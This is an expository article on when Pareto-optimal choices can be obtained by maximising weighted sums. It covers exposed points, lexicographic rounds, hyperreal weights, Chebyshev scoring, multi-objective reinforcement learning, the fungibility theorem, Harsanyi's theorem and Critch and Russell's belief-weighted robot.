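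With three criteria, the converse fails. Che and colleagues illustrate this with a "tilted cone", adapted from the 1953 paper. The cone consists of all mixtures of the apex V = (0, 1, 1) and the points on an arc of the unit circle that runs from K = (0, 1, 0) to, say, (0.6, 0.8, 0). V dominates K because they are equal on the first two criteria and V is one unit higher on the third.

The point (0.6, 0.8, 0) on the arc scores 1 under the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0.1), while V scores 0.9. Closer to K, the point (0.28, 0.96, 0) scores 1 under the weights (0.28, 0.96, 0.02), while V scores 0.98. Each point is the only maximiser under its weights, so it is efficient and exposed by strictly positive weights. In general, if a point on the arc has second coordinate *c* and we use its first two coordinates as the first two weights, it outscores V as long as the third weight is less than 1 − *c*. This bound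 is positive everywhere on the arc except at K, where it is zero. So K, which V dominates, is a limit of points that each maximise a weighted sum with strictly positive weights.

In the supplement to a later version of their paper, Che and colleagues point out that every efficient point of the tilted cone already maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights. Taking limits therefore adds no efficient points and lets in a dominated one. For the disc with a corner, however, (1, 0) can be reached from strictly positive weights only by taking limits. Neither always including limits nor always excluding them gives the right answer for both sets.

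With infinitely many criteria, even the 1953 theorem needs extra conditions. Daniilidis and colleagues consider infinite lists of payoffs *x*₁, *x*₂, … whose squares have a finite sum and which satisfy *x*₁ ≤ −*x*ₙ² for every *n* ≥ 2. The list of zeros is efficient because every other list in the set has a negative first entry. But giving up a small amount *a* on the first criterion allows a gain of √*a* on the second, so for any strictly positive weights, some other list has a higher weighted sum. The set contains no other efficient list within distance 1 of the list of zeros. Lists that maximise a weighted sum with strictly positive weights can approach the list of zeros only in the weaker sense that each entry separately approaches zero.

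### Maximising in rounds

*"Near" weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, *Econometrica*, 2024) shows that a point in a closed convex set is Pareto optimal if and only if it survives some procedure of the following kind. The agent maximises a weighted sum over the set and keeps only the points with the top score, then maximises another weighted sum over those points, and so on for finitely many rounds. The weights are never negative. Each round keeps a positive weight on every criterion that had one in the previous round and adds at least one new criterion, until all criteria have positive weights in the last round.

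Two rounds are enough to reach (1, 0) in the disc with a corner. Round one uses the weights (1, 0), and the points on the straight edge from (1, −1) to (1, 0) survive. Round two uses the weights (1, 1), which give (1, −1) a score of 0, (1, −0.5) a score of 0.5 and (1, 0) a score of 1, so only (1, 0) survives.

Every survivor is efficient. If *v* dominated a survivor *u*, it would score at least as much as *u* in every round, so it would also reach the last round. Every criterion has a positive weight in that round, so *v* would score strictly more than *u* and eliminate it.

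The other direction is harder to prove. Geometers already knew that every face of a convex set can be reached in finitely many rounds, by taking an exposed face, then an exposed face of that face, and so on, but the weights used in these rounds could be negative. Che and colleagues fix this in two steps. They first enlarge the feasible set to include every point that is no better than some feasible point on any criterion. This doesn't change which points are efficient, and it rules out negative weights in the first round, because the agent could increase the weighted sum without limit by doing worse on a negatively weighted criterion.

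A later round may still give a negative weight to a criterion that an earlier round has counted, but we can remove it by adding a multiple of the earlier weights. Suppose round one has weights (1, 0) and the geometers' theorem gives (−3, 1) for round two. All the survivors of round one have the same score under (1, 0), so we can add four times (1, 0) to the new weights, giving (1, 1), without changing the winner. The last round must count every criterion, because otherwise the surviving points of the enlarged set would include inefficient ones that are worse on the omitted criterion and no better on any other. Each round also lowers the dimension of the remaining set, so there are never more rounds than criteria.

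This procedure generalises serial dictatorship, in which people choose in a fixed order, each from what the earlier choices leave open. Che and colleagues mention that serial dictatorship is used to assign school places and housing, and describe how groups of students at Columbia University choose their suites in turn. With two criteria, each criterion can count in only one round, as each person does in a serial dictatorship. For example, the weights (1, 0) and then (0, 1) also lead to (1, 0). With three criteria, some must sometimes count in more than one round. Che and colleagues describe a set in which the efficient point (½, ½, −½) ties for best under the weights (1, 1, 0). If the next round counted only the third criterion, another survivor would beat this point. The point does survive a second round with weights (2, 1, 1), which still count the first two criteria.

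The last round may end in a tie. Equal weights on A and B are strictly positive, so the procedure can stop after one round with every point on the edge from A to B tied. Further rounds cannot isolate the fair coin, because any weighted sum is either constant along the edge or highest at one end. Maximising in rounds separates efficient options from dominated ones and can single out any efficient extreme point, but not a mixture.

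Che and colleagues also show that a single nonlinear score can replace the rounds. For the disc with a corner, each option's score can be the smaller of *x*₁ − 1 and *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1. The point (1, 0) scores 0, and every other option scores below 0 because it has either *x*₁ below 1 or *x*₁ = 1 and a negative *x*₂. In the supplement, they nevertheless regard such scores as further from a weighted sum than maximising in rounds, because they know of no natural axioms that characterise such scores.

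### Infinitesimal weights and ordered beliefs

A single weighted sum can also replace the rounds if its weights may include infinitesimals. An infinitesimal ε is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Such numbers belong to the hyperreals, which extend the real numbers and obey the usual rules of arithmetic. Adding ε times the second weights, (1, 1), to the first, (1, 0), gives (1 + ε, ε). The option (1, 0) then scores 1 + ε, and (1, −1) scores 1. Any other point on the circle scores lower under the first weights by a positive real amount, which no real multiple of ε can make up, so (1, 0) wins outright. Barbanel and Taylor (2009), in *Characterizing Pareto Optimality Using Hyperreal Numbers*, had already used hyperreals to avoid an iterative procedure in fair division theory.

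An agent with such weights is close to a maximiser of an ordinary weighted sum, and Che and colleagues show exactly how close. They start from a theorem by d'Aspremont and Gevers about complete and transitive rankings of payoff vectors. Such a ranking comes from strictly positive real weights if and only if it satisfies three axioms. It must respect dominance. The order of two options must stay the same if we add the same vector to both or multiply both by the same positive number. The ranking must also be continuous, meaning that sufficiently small changes in the payoffs never overturn a strict preference.

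The agent that maximises (1, 0) first and (1, 1) second violates continuity. It prefers (1, 0) to (1, −1), but lowering the first payoff of (1, 0) by a billionth reverses the preference. The agent still satisfies a weaker axiom, which says that for every strict preference there is at least one criterion on which a small change to the better option leaves it better. Here that is the second criterion, since (1, −0.5) still beats (1, −1). Che and colleagues prove that replacing continuity with this weaker axiom gives exactly the rankings that come from maximising in rounds. Hyperreal weights also allow rankings that violate the weaker axiom. Under the weights (1, 1 + ε), for example, (0, 1) beats (1, 0) by ε, and any real reduction in either of its payoffs reverses the ranking.

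In decision theory, the rounds correspond to an ordered list of beliefs. An expected utility maximiser that gives some worlds probability zero may choose a dominated act, and it has no conditional probabilities to use if one of those worlds turns out to be actual. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) addresses both problems by giving the agent an ordered list of probability distributions, called lexicographic beliefs. The agent compares acts by their expected utility under the first distribution, uses the second only to break ties, and so on down the list. If every world has positive probability somewhere on the list, the agent never chooses a dominated act, for the same reason that no dominated point survives all the rounds.

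An agent picks (1, 0) from the disc with a corner if its first distribution gives world 1 probability one and its second gives each world one half. To see how the agent learns, suppose there are three worlds, and a lamp is red in world 1 and green in worlds 2 and 3. The first distribution gives world 1 probability one, and the second gives the three worlds 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If the lamp is green, the agent drops the first distribution, which gave green probability zero, and rescales the second to 0.25 for world 2 and 0.75 for world 3.

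This agent will not give up a penny in world 1 for a fortune in world 2, but it still plans for world 2. That seems an odd attitude to ordinary risks, but it is easier to understand in a game. A player may be certain that her opponent won't make a particular mistake and still prefer, among equally good strategies, the one that would punish that mistake.

Duanmu and Roy (2016) use infinitesimals for a different purpose in their statistical paper *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*. A decision rule is *extended admissible* if no other rule has a lower risk by some fixed margin in every state of the world. With finitely many states, this is weak Pareto optimality, which even the dominated point (1, −1) satisfies. Duanmu and Roy focus on infinitely many states, where a sensible rule may not be optimal under any ordinary prior. They prove that a rule with finite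 risks is extended admissible if and only if, for some prior that may involve hyperreal numbers, its expected risk is within an infinitesimal of the lowest possible.

Suppose a statistician estimates an unknown mean from one measurement with variance 1, and judges the estimate by its squared error. If she reports the measurement, her risk is 1 whatever the mean is. Under a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation *K*, the best possible expected risk is *K*²/(*K*² + 1), which is lower than hers by 1/(*K*² + 1). This gap is about 0.01 for *K* = 10, positive for every finite *K*, and infinitesimal if *K* is an infinite hyperreal number. The infinitesimal appears here because the prior spreads out without limit, whereas for (1, 0) it was needed to break a tie. Duanmu and Roy show that ordinary priors are enough if the states form a compact space, such as the means between −5 and 5,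 and risks vary continuously. Their follow-up, *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, deals with admissibility itself.

### Unexposed beliefs

Beliefs can also be exposed or unexposed. Some decision theorists represent an agent's uncertainty by a convex set of probability distributions. On one version of this view, the agent strictly prefers one gamble to another if and only if every distribution in the set gives the first a higher expected utility. We can then ask whether the agent's preferences determine which distributions are in the set.

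Removing an extreme distribution from the set changes the agent's strict preferences exactly when that distribution is exposed. If it is exposed, there are two gambles with equal expected utility under it, one of which is better under every other distribution in the set. The agent strictly prefers that gamble only once the exposed distribution is removed. If it is unexposed, any two gambles that tie under it also tie under some other distribution in the set, so removing it creates no new strict preference. With three possible worlds, for example, the set can have the shape of the disc with a corner, and no comparison of two gambles would reveal whether it includes the point where the straight edge meets the circle.

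*Even convexity* excludes such hidden gaps. A set is evenly convex if every point outside it lies on a hyperplane that misses the set. If we remove (0.6, 0.8) from the disc with a corner, the line that touched the set there now misses it, so the set is still evenly convex. If we remove (1, 0), the only line through that point that could miss the set is the vertical one, but it meets the rest of the straight edge, so the set is no longer evenly convex.

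Van Camp and Seidenfeld's *Exposing some points of interest about non-exposed points of desirability* considers non-exposed points for agents described by the gambles they find desirable. It refers to Cozman's work on evenly convex sets of probabilities and to Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's 1995 representation of partially ordered preferences. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) notes that the 1995 theory is more general than its rivals because its sets of expected utilities need be neither open nor closed. The added generality concerns the boundaries of these sets, where exposed and non-exposed points differ.

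### Merging agents

A commenter on Demski's essay *Complete Class* proposed a way for several AI systems with bounded utility functions to merge into one and reach any point on their Pareto frontier. The merged system could maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, which reaches the "pointy" points. It could maximise an ordered list of such sums, for example U + V with ties broken by U, which reaches some of the points at the ends of flat parts. The original systems could also choose at random which list to give it, which reaches the rest of the flat parts.

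Another participant doubted that the ordered lists were necessary, since every point on a face of a polyhedron is a mixture of that face's corners. The proposer replied that a frontier may pass smoothly from flat to curved. Both were right about the cases they had in mind. An example of the second case is the set of all mixtures of points in the unit disc and the point (√2, 0), which is about (1.41, 0). Its frontier follows the circle from (0, 1) to about (0.71, 0.71) and then runs straight down to (1.41, 0). The point (0.71, 0.71) maximises a weighted sum only when the weights are equal, and then it ties with the whole straight part. It is also extreme, so randomising among other points cannot produce it. The ordered list "maximise U + V, then V" selects it.

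If the systems choose among finitely many policies and their mixtures, they can leave out the lists. They would lose little by leaving them out on a curved frontier too, because strictly positive weights can get them as close as they like to any efficient point, by the theorem of Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell. On a flat part, they may still need to randomise to select a particular mixture.

At least for a closed and bounded convex set, lists can single out every efficient extreme point if they can have as many entries as there are merging systems. The proposer thought they would reach only some of the points at the ends of flat parts. The proof by Che and colleagues isolates a whole efficient face in at most as many rounds as there are criteria, and an extreme point is a face by itself. Any other efficient point lies in a face whose points are all efficient, and with *n* systems it is a mixture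 of at most *n* of that face's extreme points. The full recipe therefore reaches the whole frontier.

But a lottery is efficient only if all its possible outcomes lie on the same efficient face. Suppose two systems have the unit disc as their feasible set, and toss a fair coin to decide whether their merged system will maximise U or V. It ends up at (1, 0) or (0, 1), for an average of (0.5, 0.5). Equal weights on U and V would have given both systems about 0.71. The systems should therefore agree on the weights that pick out the face and leave only the tie-breaking to chance.

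With A and B, that means agreeing to maximise U + V and tossing a coin to decide whether to break ties by U or by V. One of them then gets nothing, so the agreement works only if the loser cannot back out. The recipe also does not specify which efficient point the systems should aim for.

One way to choose is Nash bargaining, in which the parties maximise the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal, with each gain raised to a power that reflects that party's bargaining strength. If A and B are the basic options and both systems would get zero without a deal, equal strengths lead to a fair coin, and strengths of 0.8 and 0.2 lead to a coin that picks A with probability 0.8. Maximising this product can single out a mixture on a flat edge, which maximising a weighted sum cannot do. Che and colleagues prove that if all payoffs are positive, a point is Pareto optimal if and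 only if it results from some sequence of such negotiations, with each round bringing in more of the parties until all are included.

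## What changes when options cannot be mixed?

The results about exposed points assume that the agent can mix its options. Suppose instead that it must choose one of A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10) and C = (4, 4). All three are efficient, but an agent that maximizes a weighted sum never chooses C, because A or B always scores higher. As the weight on the first criterion rises past half the total weight, the agent switches directly from B to A.

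In optimisation, an efficient option is *unsupported* if it does not maximise any weighted sum of the objectives. *ParetoChat* (2026) notes that methods that use weighted sums can miss such options when the feasible set is nonconvex or consists of separate points.

### Why the hyperplane proof fails

The proof needs a straight line with the feasible options on one side and *P*, the set of points strictly better than C on both criteria, on the other. *P* contains none of the three options, so the two sets still don't overlap. But any line with A and B on one side also has every point between them on that side, including (5, 5), which lies in *P*. No line can separate the two sets, so the proof yields no weights.

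The proof requires slightly less than convexity. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states the theorem for feasible sets that become convex once we add every point that is no better on any criterion than some feasible point. For example, the quarter-circle arc from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is not convex. If larger coordinates are better, adding the worse points makes the set convex, so weighted sums still reach every point on the arc. If the coordinates are costs, however, the middle of the arc bulges toward higher costs, and every weighted sum is lowest at one end or the other.

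Jadbabaie, Shah and Sinclair (2024) proved in *Multi-Objective LQR with Linear Scalarization* that weighted sums recover every efficient trade-off in the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. An agent that can't mix options may therefore face no unsupported ones.

### Scores that pick the compromise

An agent that ranks options by their lower coordinate chooses C, which scores 4 while A and B score 0. If the coordinates are payoffs under different models of the environment, this is the worst-case rule that *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies. An agent that requires at least 1 on the second coordinate and then maximises the first also chooses C, because A fails the requirement and B scores 0 on the first coordinate while C scores 4.

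Weighted Chebyshev scoring (many authors write "Tchebycheff") generalises the worst-case rule. It starts from an ideal point *z*, which combines the best value available on each criterion, and gives an option *x* the score

max(*λ*₁(*z*₁ − *x*₁), …, *λ*ₙ(*z*ₙ − *x*ₙ)),

where the *λ*s are positive weights that add up to 1. The score is the option's worst weighted shortfall from the ideal, so the lowest score wins. In the example the ideal point is (10, 10). With equal weights, A and B each have a worst weighted shortfall of 5 and C has one of 3. C wins whenever the first weight is between 0.375 and 0.625.

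To reach a particular efficient option *u*, we can make each weight proportional to 1/(*z*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ), so that all the weighted shortfalls of *u* are equal. The points that score lower than *u* are then those closer to the ideal, and so strictly better, on every criterion. These points are exactly the set *P*, which contains no feasible option, so the argument doesn't need convexity. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) places the ideal point slightly above the best available values, which avoids dividing by zero at options like A.

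The argument uses only weak Pareto optimality, and the method's flaw is that it can pick an option that is only weakly Pareto optimal. Suppose the agent has a fourth option, (4, 5), which dominates C. With equal weights, both have a worst weighted shortfall of 3, on the first criterion, and the extra unit on the second doesn't affect the score. The agent may therefore pick C. Qiu and colleagues prove that an option is Pareto optimal if it is the only one with the lowest score, and that every Pareto optimal payoff vector is the only winner under some weights. For (4, 5), those weights can be 5/11 and 6/11. Another remedy is to add a tiny multiple of the weighted sum of the shortfalls, which breaks the tie in favour of (4, 5). *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) uses this version.

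*SURF* (2026) tested both kinds of score on the quarter circle of costs and on another front that curves the wrong way for weighted sums. With evenly spaced weights, weighted sums found only the two ends of each front, while Chebyshev scoring found 16 different points. The ideal point was known in advance because both fronts have simple formulas, but a learning agent usually has to estimate it. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with several objectives, uses a moving estimate. Its experiments favoured a smoothed Chebyshev score over weighted sums on highly nonconvex fronts.

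How much this matters depends on how sharply the criteria conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses Chebyshev scoring to improve harnesses, the software that turns a language model into an agent. In its search on one coding benchmark, two harnesses were undominated in the early rounds, but by the last round a single harness was best on both objectives, so any positive weights would have selected it.

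Chebyshev scoring also helps an agent that can mix options, if the agent applies the score to expected payoffs. A weighted sum that selects one mixture of A and B selects all of them. Under Chebyshev scoring, a weight of *λ* on the first criterion selects the mixture that takes A with probability *λ*, so each mixture has its own weights.

### When can an agent mix?

In some settings randomising is possible but unacceptable. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a patient's treatment, which a doctor probably shouldn't decide by flipping a coin.

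If the choice comes up repeatedly and the payoffs accumulate, the agent can get the benefits of mixing without randomizing. Choosing A today and B tomorrow yields (10, 10) in total, while choosing C twice yields (8, 8). Discounting makes alternating less effective, because whichever criterion comes second counts for less. An example from 1982 by D. J. White, which Roijers and colleagues adapt, has three actions that yield (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) each time they are chosen. Among policies that always repeat the same action, all three are efficient. Alternating between the first two dominates always taking the third if each step counts for more than half as much as the step before. With A, B and C, the threshold is two thirds.

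An agent that chooses only once cannot get an intermediate outcome by randomizing. If the two coordinates are goals, flipping a fair coin to choose between A and B always leaves the agent with 10 on one goal and nothing on the other.

### Averaging before or after scoring

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error with a separate reward for each objective, have names for the two ways of judging that coin. Let *R* be the vector of total rewards from one run and *u* the function that turns a vector into a score. The *scalarised expected return* (SER) is the score of the average vector, *u*(E[*R*]). The *expected scalarised return* (ESR) is the average of the scores from each run, E[*u*(*R*)]. The two are equal when *u* is a weighted sum. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third method, which scores the reward at each time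 step and adds up the results.

The table applies all three to a *u* that takes the smaller coordinate.

| Plan | Average, then score (SER) | Score each run, then average (ESR) | Score each step, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin between A and B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A, then B | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C twice | 8 | 8 | 8 |

An agent prefers the coin to C if it averages outcomes before scoring them, but prefers C if it scores each run separately. Scoring each step favours C even over two rounds, and this method makes sense if a bad combination is harmful as soon as it occurs.

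*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three actions in which *u* is the sum of the logarithms of the two rewards. The two outer actions score log 9 each and the middle one scores log 16. An even mixture of the outer actions scores log 25 if we average the rewards before applying *u* (SER), but only log 9 if we apply *u* to each run and then average (ESR). Rewards of (1, 9), (4, 4) and (9, 1) would produce these figures. The best policy is therefore a coin toss between the outer actions under SER and the middle action under ESR. No weighted sum of the two rewards selects the middle action.

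An agent that scores each run is maximising expected utility, with *u* as the utility of a complete outcome. The expected score of a mixture is then the average of the scores of its parts, so a coin toss can never beat the better of the two options it chooses between. Choosing C therefore isn't a waste, even when the agent could toss a coin instead. The coin dominates C when we compare average payoffs one criterion at a time, but that comparison leaves out whether the good results occur in the same run.

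The right order depends on what the agent, or the person it serves, cares about. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe a traveller who weighs time, cost and comfort. Someone who makes the same journey every day may want a good balance on average, while someone else may want every journey to be balanced. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) points out that a patient weighing a cure against its side effects cares about their own outcome rather than the average over all patients. Even so, *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that work on single agents with several objectives mostly averages first.

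An agent that scores each run also needs a different notion of dominance. In *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021) build one from stochastic dominance, which compares probability distributions of outcomes instead of averages. The fair coin doesn't dominate C in this sense, because it scores zero on the second criterion half the time and C never does.

With a nonlinear score, the best action can also depend on what the agent has already received. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, the score is again the smaller total, and the agent must choose between (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has already collected (3, 3), it should take (4, 4), for a total of (7, 7). If it has collected (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), because that brings the total to (5, 5), while (4, 4) would bring it to (9, 4). An observer who saw only these final choices might think the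 agent inconsistent.

### Which policies are worth keeping?

A designer who doesn't know the weights in advance can have the program prepare several policies and choose among them later. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that produces several minerals whose prices change daily. For every choice of weights, a *convex coverage set* contains at least one policy with the highest weighted sum. For every policy, a *Pareto coverage set* contains one that dominates it or has the same payoffs. If A, B and C cannot be mixed, A and B form a convex coverage set, but a Pareto coverage set needs all three.

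With three sites like these, the mine's owner might prefer the third, which yields less in total but contains both minerals and so partly satisfies two groups of clients. A program that kept only a convex coverage set would never offer that site.

If the program can randomise, A and B are enough again, because mixing them gives every other efficient payoff vector. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a Pareto coverage set is needed only when policies must be deterministic and the score may be nonlinear. But their reasoning applies the score to average payoffs. If the owner scores each outcome instead, no mixture of A and B can replace C.

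For over a decade, many researchers believed that policies which respond only to the current state produce non-convex feasible sets, and they faulted weighted sums for missing much of the front. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the feasible set is convex if these policies can randomise at each step. Weighted sums can then reach every efficient policy in principle, but almost all weights select a deterministic policy at a corner of the set, and almost all efficient payoff vectors require randomising. Lu and colleagues propose adding a strongly concave bonus to the rewards, which favours randomising and in effect rounds off the set's flat edges.

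Even a nonlinear score needs only limited randomising if it applies to averages. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that with *K* objectives, mixing at most *K* efficient deterministic policies is enough to optimise any score that respects dominance.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared weighted sums with Chebyshev scores in a game where a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasure lies farther away and the submarine loses one point per step, which gives a front with unsupported points. They trained one learning algorithm with each kind of score, using 11 weight settings, 400,000 steps per setting and 10 random seeds. They also ran Pareto Q-learning, which learns many efficient policies at once. All three methods ended with similar *hypervolume*, the area that the discovered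 policies dominate above a fixed reference point, but Pareto Q-learning reached that level much faster.

Similar hypervolume is weak evidence that weighted sums found the unsupported policies. Measured from (−10, −10), A and B alone dominate an area of 300, and adding C raises it only to 316. Across this game and a larger one with three objectives, Shah and Jeewa found that both kinds of score often lost solutions found during training, and that it was hard to choose weights that covered the whole front. Chebyshev scoring is not guaranteed to reach an efficient policy when a learner uses it to pick one action at a time. One likely reason is that the learner scores only future rewards, but the right action may depend on rewards already received.

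The algorithm in *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) searches for the Pareto front by solving a sequence of single-objective problems, without a grid of weights chosen in advance. At each step, it gives an upper bound on how far away any undiscovered efficient policy can be.

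## Does efficiency in every decision give an agent one fixed utility function?

The hyperplane argument finds weights for one efficient choice from one convex feasible set. An agent with a utility function needs the same weights for all its choices. If we call the feasible set of a single decision a menu, the two claims differ only in word order:

- For every menu, there are weights under which the agent's choice scores highest.
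- There are weights under which, for every menu, the agent's choice scores highest.

An agent can choose efficiently from every menu without maximising one fixed weighted sum, because its choices from different menus may require different weights.

### The fungibility theorem and the objection to it

*A fungibility theorem* applies the hyperplane argument to people with several competing goals. If someone's policy does not maximise any weighted sum of their goals, another policy dominates it. Nisan concludes that this person has a reason to pick suitable weights and maximise the weighted sum. For instance, an hour of their time should then be worth the same number of dollars at the margin in every decision.

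Commenters on the post objected that the theorem does not support this conclusion. One described a decision procedure as a function that takes a menu and returns a choice. Such a function can return an efficient option from every menu and still need different weights for different menus, so no single weighted sum reproduces it. Another commenter similarly wrote that finding coefficients that work for each situation separately "is not what being an optimizer is".

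### A bargainer with two menus

Nash bargaining is such a procedure. It picks the point with the largest product of two payoffs. On a menu whose frontier runs straight from (10, 0) to (0, 10), it picks (5, 5). On a menu whose frontier runs straight from (10, 0) to (0, 20), it picks (5, 10). Both choices are efficient, but (5, 5) scores highest only if the two criteria have equal weight, and (5, 10) only if the first criterion has twice the weight of the second.

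Suppose each menu comes up with probability one half. The bargainer's policy then yields (5, 7.5) on average. The table compares it with the policies that use fixed weights.

| Weight on criterion 1, as a multiple of the weight on criterion 2 | Choice from first menu | Choice from second menu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | (0, 10) | (0, 20) | (0, 15) |
| Between 1 and 2 | (10, 0) | (0, 20) | (5, 10) |
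| Above 2 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| None: largest product on each menu | (5, 5) | (5, 10) | (5, 7.5) |

The average (5, 10) dominates (5, 7.5), so the bargainer could do better on average even though it never makes an inefficient choice. Gaining a unit of criterion 1 means giving up one unit of criterion 2 on the first menu and two units on the second. The bargainer could move from (5, 5) to (6, 4) on the first menu and from (5, 10) to (4, 12) on the second. Its average on criterion 1 would stay the same and its average on criterion 2 would rise by half a unit. It can repeat this until it reaches (10, 0) on the first menu and (0, 20) on the second.

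The general argument is the earlier one about responding to observations, with the menu as the observation. If the agent can mix policies, then for any efficient policy there are weights under which its average payoff scores highest. The agent's choice from one menu does not limit its choice from another, so it must choose a highest-scoring option, under the same weights, from every menu that has a positive probability.

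The waste comes from applying the product rule separately to each menu. If the agent instead applies the rule once, to the average payoffs of whole policies, it picks (5, 10), the efficient average.

### What the policy argument assumes

Nisan replied to the commenters, roughly, that if an agent has a prior over the situations it will face and can bind itself to a policy, its only decision is which policy to choose. An efficient policy then uses one set of weights throughout.

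This answer makes the weights depend on the prior. Suppose the agent applies the product rule to whole policies. If the first menu has probability 0.9, the best average is (5.5, 5.5), which scores highest only under equal weights. If that probability is 0.1, the best average is (5, 10), which scores highest only if criterion 1 has twice the weight of criterion 2. The agent's policy is efficient under each prior, but no fixed weights fit its behaviour under both. Nisan suggested that an agent unsure which prior to use could average its candidate priors and choose a policy using the average. The agent then makes the decisive choice earlier, but the weights still depend on what it expects at that point.

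The answer also depends on when we judge the policy. Once the first menu has arrived, nothing on it dominates (5, 5), so an agent that considers only its present beliefs has no reason to regret choosing it. We can see the waste only if we judge the policy while both menus are still possible. In an addendum, Nisan accepted that beliefs heavily affect which policies dominate the person's own, and that it isn't clear whether the person should use present or past beliefs.

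If the coordinates represent people, the agreement needs the same protection as the coin toss between merging AI systems, because person 2 gets nothing when the first menu comes up.

Finally, the agent has to care about averages. A commenter imagined someone who needs both food and water and must choose between 1,000 units of one and 100 units of each. Tossing a coin to decide which one to get 1,000 units of gives an average of 500 units of each, but by the commenter's figures the person would die after a day, whereas 100 units of each would last more than three months. The natural reply is to apply the theorem to survival, since food and water are only means to it. Anyone using the theorem must therefore first list the goals worth pursuing separately, which the theorem does not identify.

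### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi had derived weighted sums from different assumptions. As Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler recount in *No-Betting Pareto Dominance* (2012), he assumed that every individual and society as a whole satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that everyone knows the probabilities. If society also respects preferences that all its members share, its utility function must be a linear combination of theirs.

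In the proof, two lotteries that give every person the same expected utility must be equally good for society, so society's expected utility depends only on the individual expected utilities. If a fair coin toss determines which of two lotteries is used, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities under the two lotteries, and the same is true for society. Only weighted sums, up to an added constant, preserve averages in this way.

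Harsanyi's theorem assumes that society has a utility function and shows what form it takes. The fungibility theorem does not assume an overall utility function, but it does require an efficient policy. Both rely on a single set of probabilities. That is easy to accept for one person with several goals, because the person has one set of beliefs. People in a group usually disagree about what will happen as well as about what they want. According to Gilboa and colleagues, later work by Hylland and Zeckhauser and by Mongin showed that Harsanyi's result does not extend to this case. In general, a group's utilities and probabilities cannot both be combined so that society satisfies the same axioms as its members and still respects their unanimous preferences.

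### Different beliefs and shifting weights

Critch and Russell drop the assumption of shared beliefs but still require efficiency. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

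If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. Suppose instead that it gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if the cake is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both do better by their own estimates, because the policy is a bet that each expects to win.

A robot that sees the colour and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities cannot carry out this policy. It always gives Bob the cake if Alice's share of the total weight is below one third, always splits the cake if her share is between one third and two thirds, and always gives Alice the cake if it is above two thirds. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot may break ties by colour, but Critch and Russell check that either Alice or Bob still expects less than 27.

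To see what an efficient robot does, describe each policy by two numbers, Alice's expected utility under her beliefs and Bob's under his. Mixing policies averages both numbers, so the feasible set is convex and an efficient policy maximises *w*₁E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂E₂[*U*₂] for some weights. Here E₁ is an expectation under Alice's beliefs and E₂ is one under Bob's. As before, the robot's response to an observation *o* affects only the terms for that observation:

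*w*₁P₁(*o*) × E₁[*U*₁ | *o*] + *w*₂P₂(*o*) × E₂[*U*₂ | *o*]

After seeing *o*, the robot therefore acts as if each person's initial weight were multiplied by the probability they gave to *o*, so Alice's weight becomes *w*₁P₁(*o*) and Bob's becomes *w*₂P₂(*o*). If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. The same bet is best for any initial weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11.

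These multiplications accumulate over a sequence of observations. If Alice repeatedly gives the next observation twice the probability that Bob does, her weight relative to his doubles each time and grows about a thousandfold after ten observations. Someone who gave probability zero to an observation that occurs loses all influence from then on. If Alice and Bob share the same beliefs, the two factors are always equal, so the ratio of their weights never changes and Harsanyi's formula holds as a special case. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, present the result as a more precise generalisation of Harsanyi's theorem.

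The rule for changing the weights has the same form as Bayes' rule, so the robot can still be described as an expected utility maximiser, one that is unsure how a hidden coin landed. If the coin landed heads, the world works as Alice believes and her utility function is the right one to maximise, and if it landed tails, the same goes for Bob. A robot that learns about the coin from observation and maximises expected utility will do exactly what efficiency requires. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, calls the coin a fiction and notes that many philosophers would regard such a link between facts and values as a type error. Critch also speculates that a person implicitly following such a policy might experience the shift in weights as discovering the answer to a moral question.

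So the robot has a fixed utility function, but one of its inputs is the outcome of an imaginary coin toss. If we consider only the divisions of the cake, the robot's ranking of them changes with the colour.

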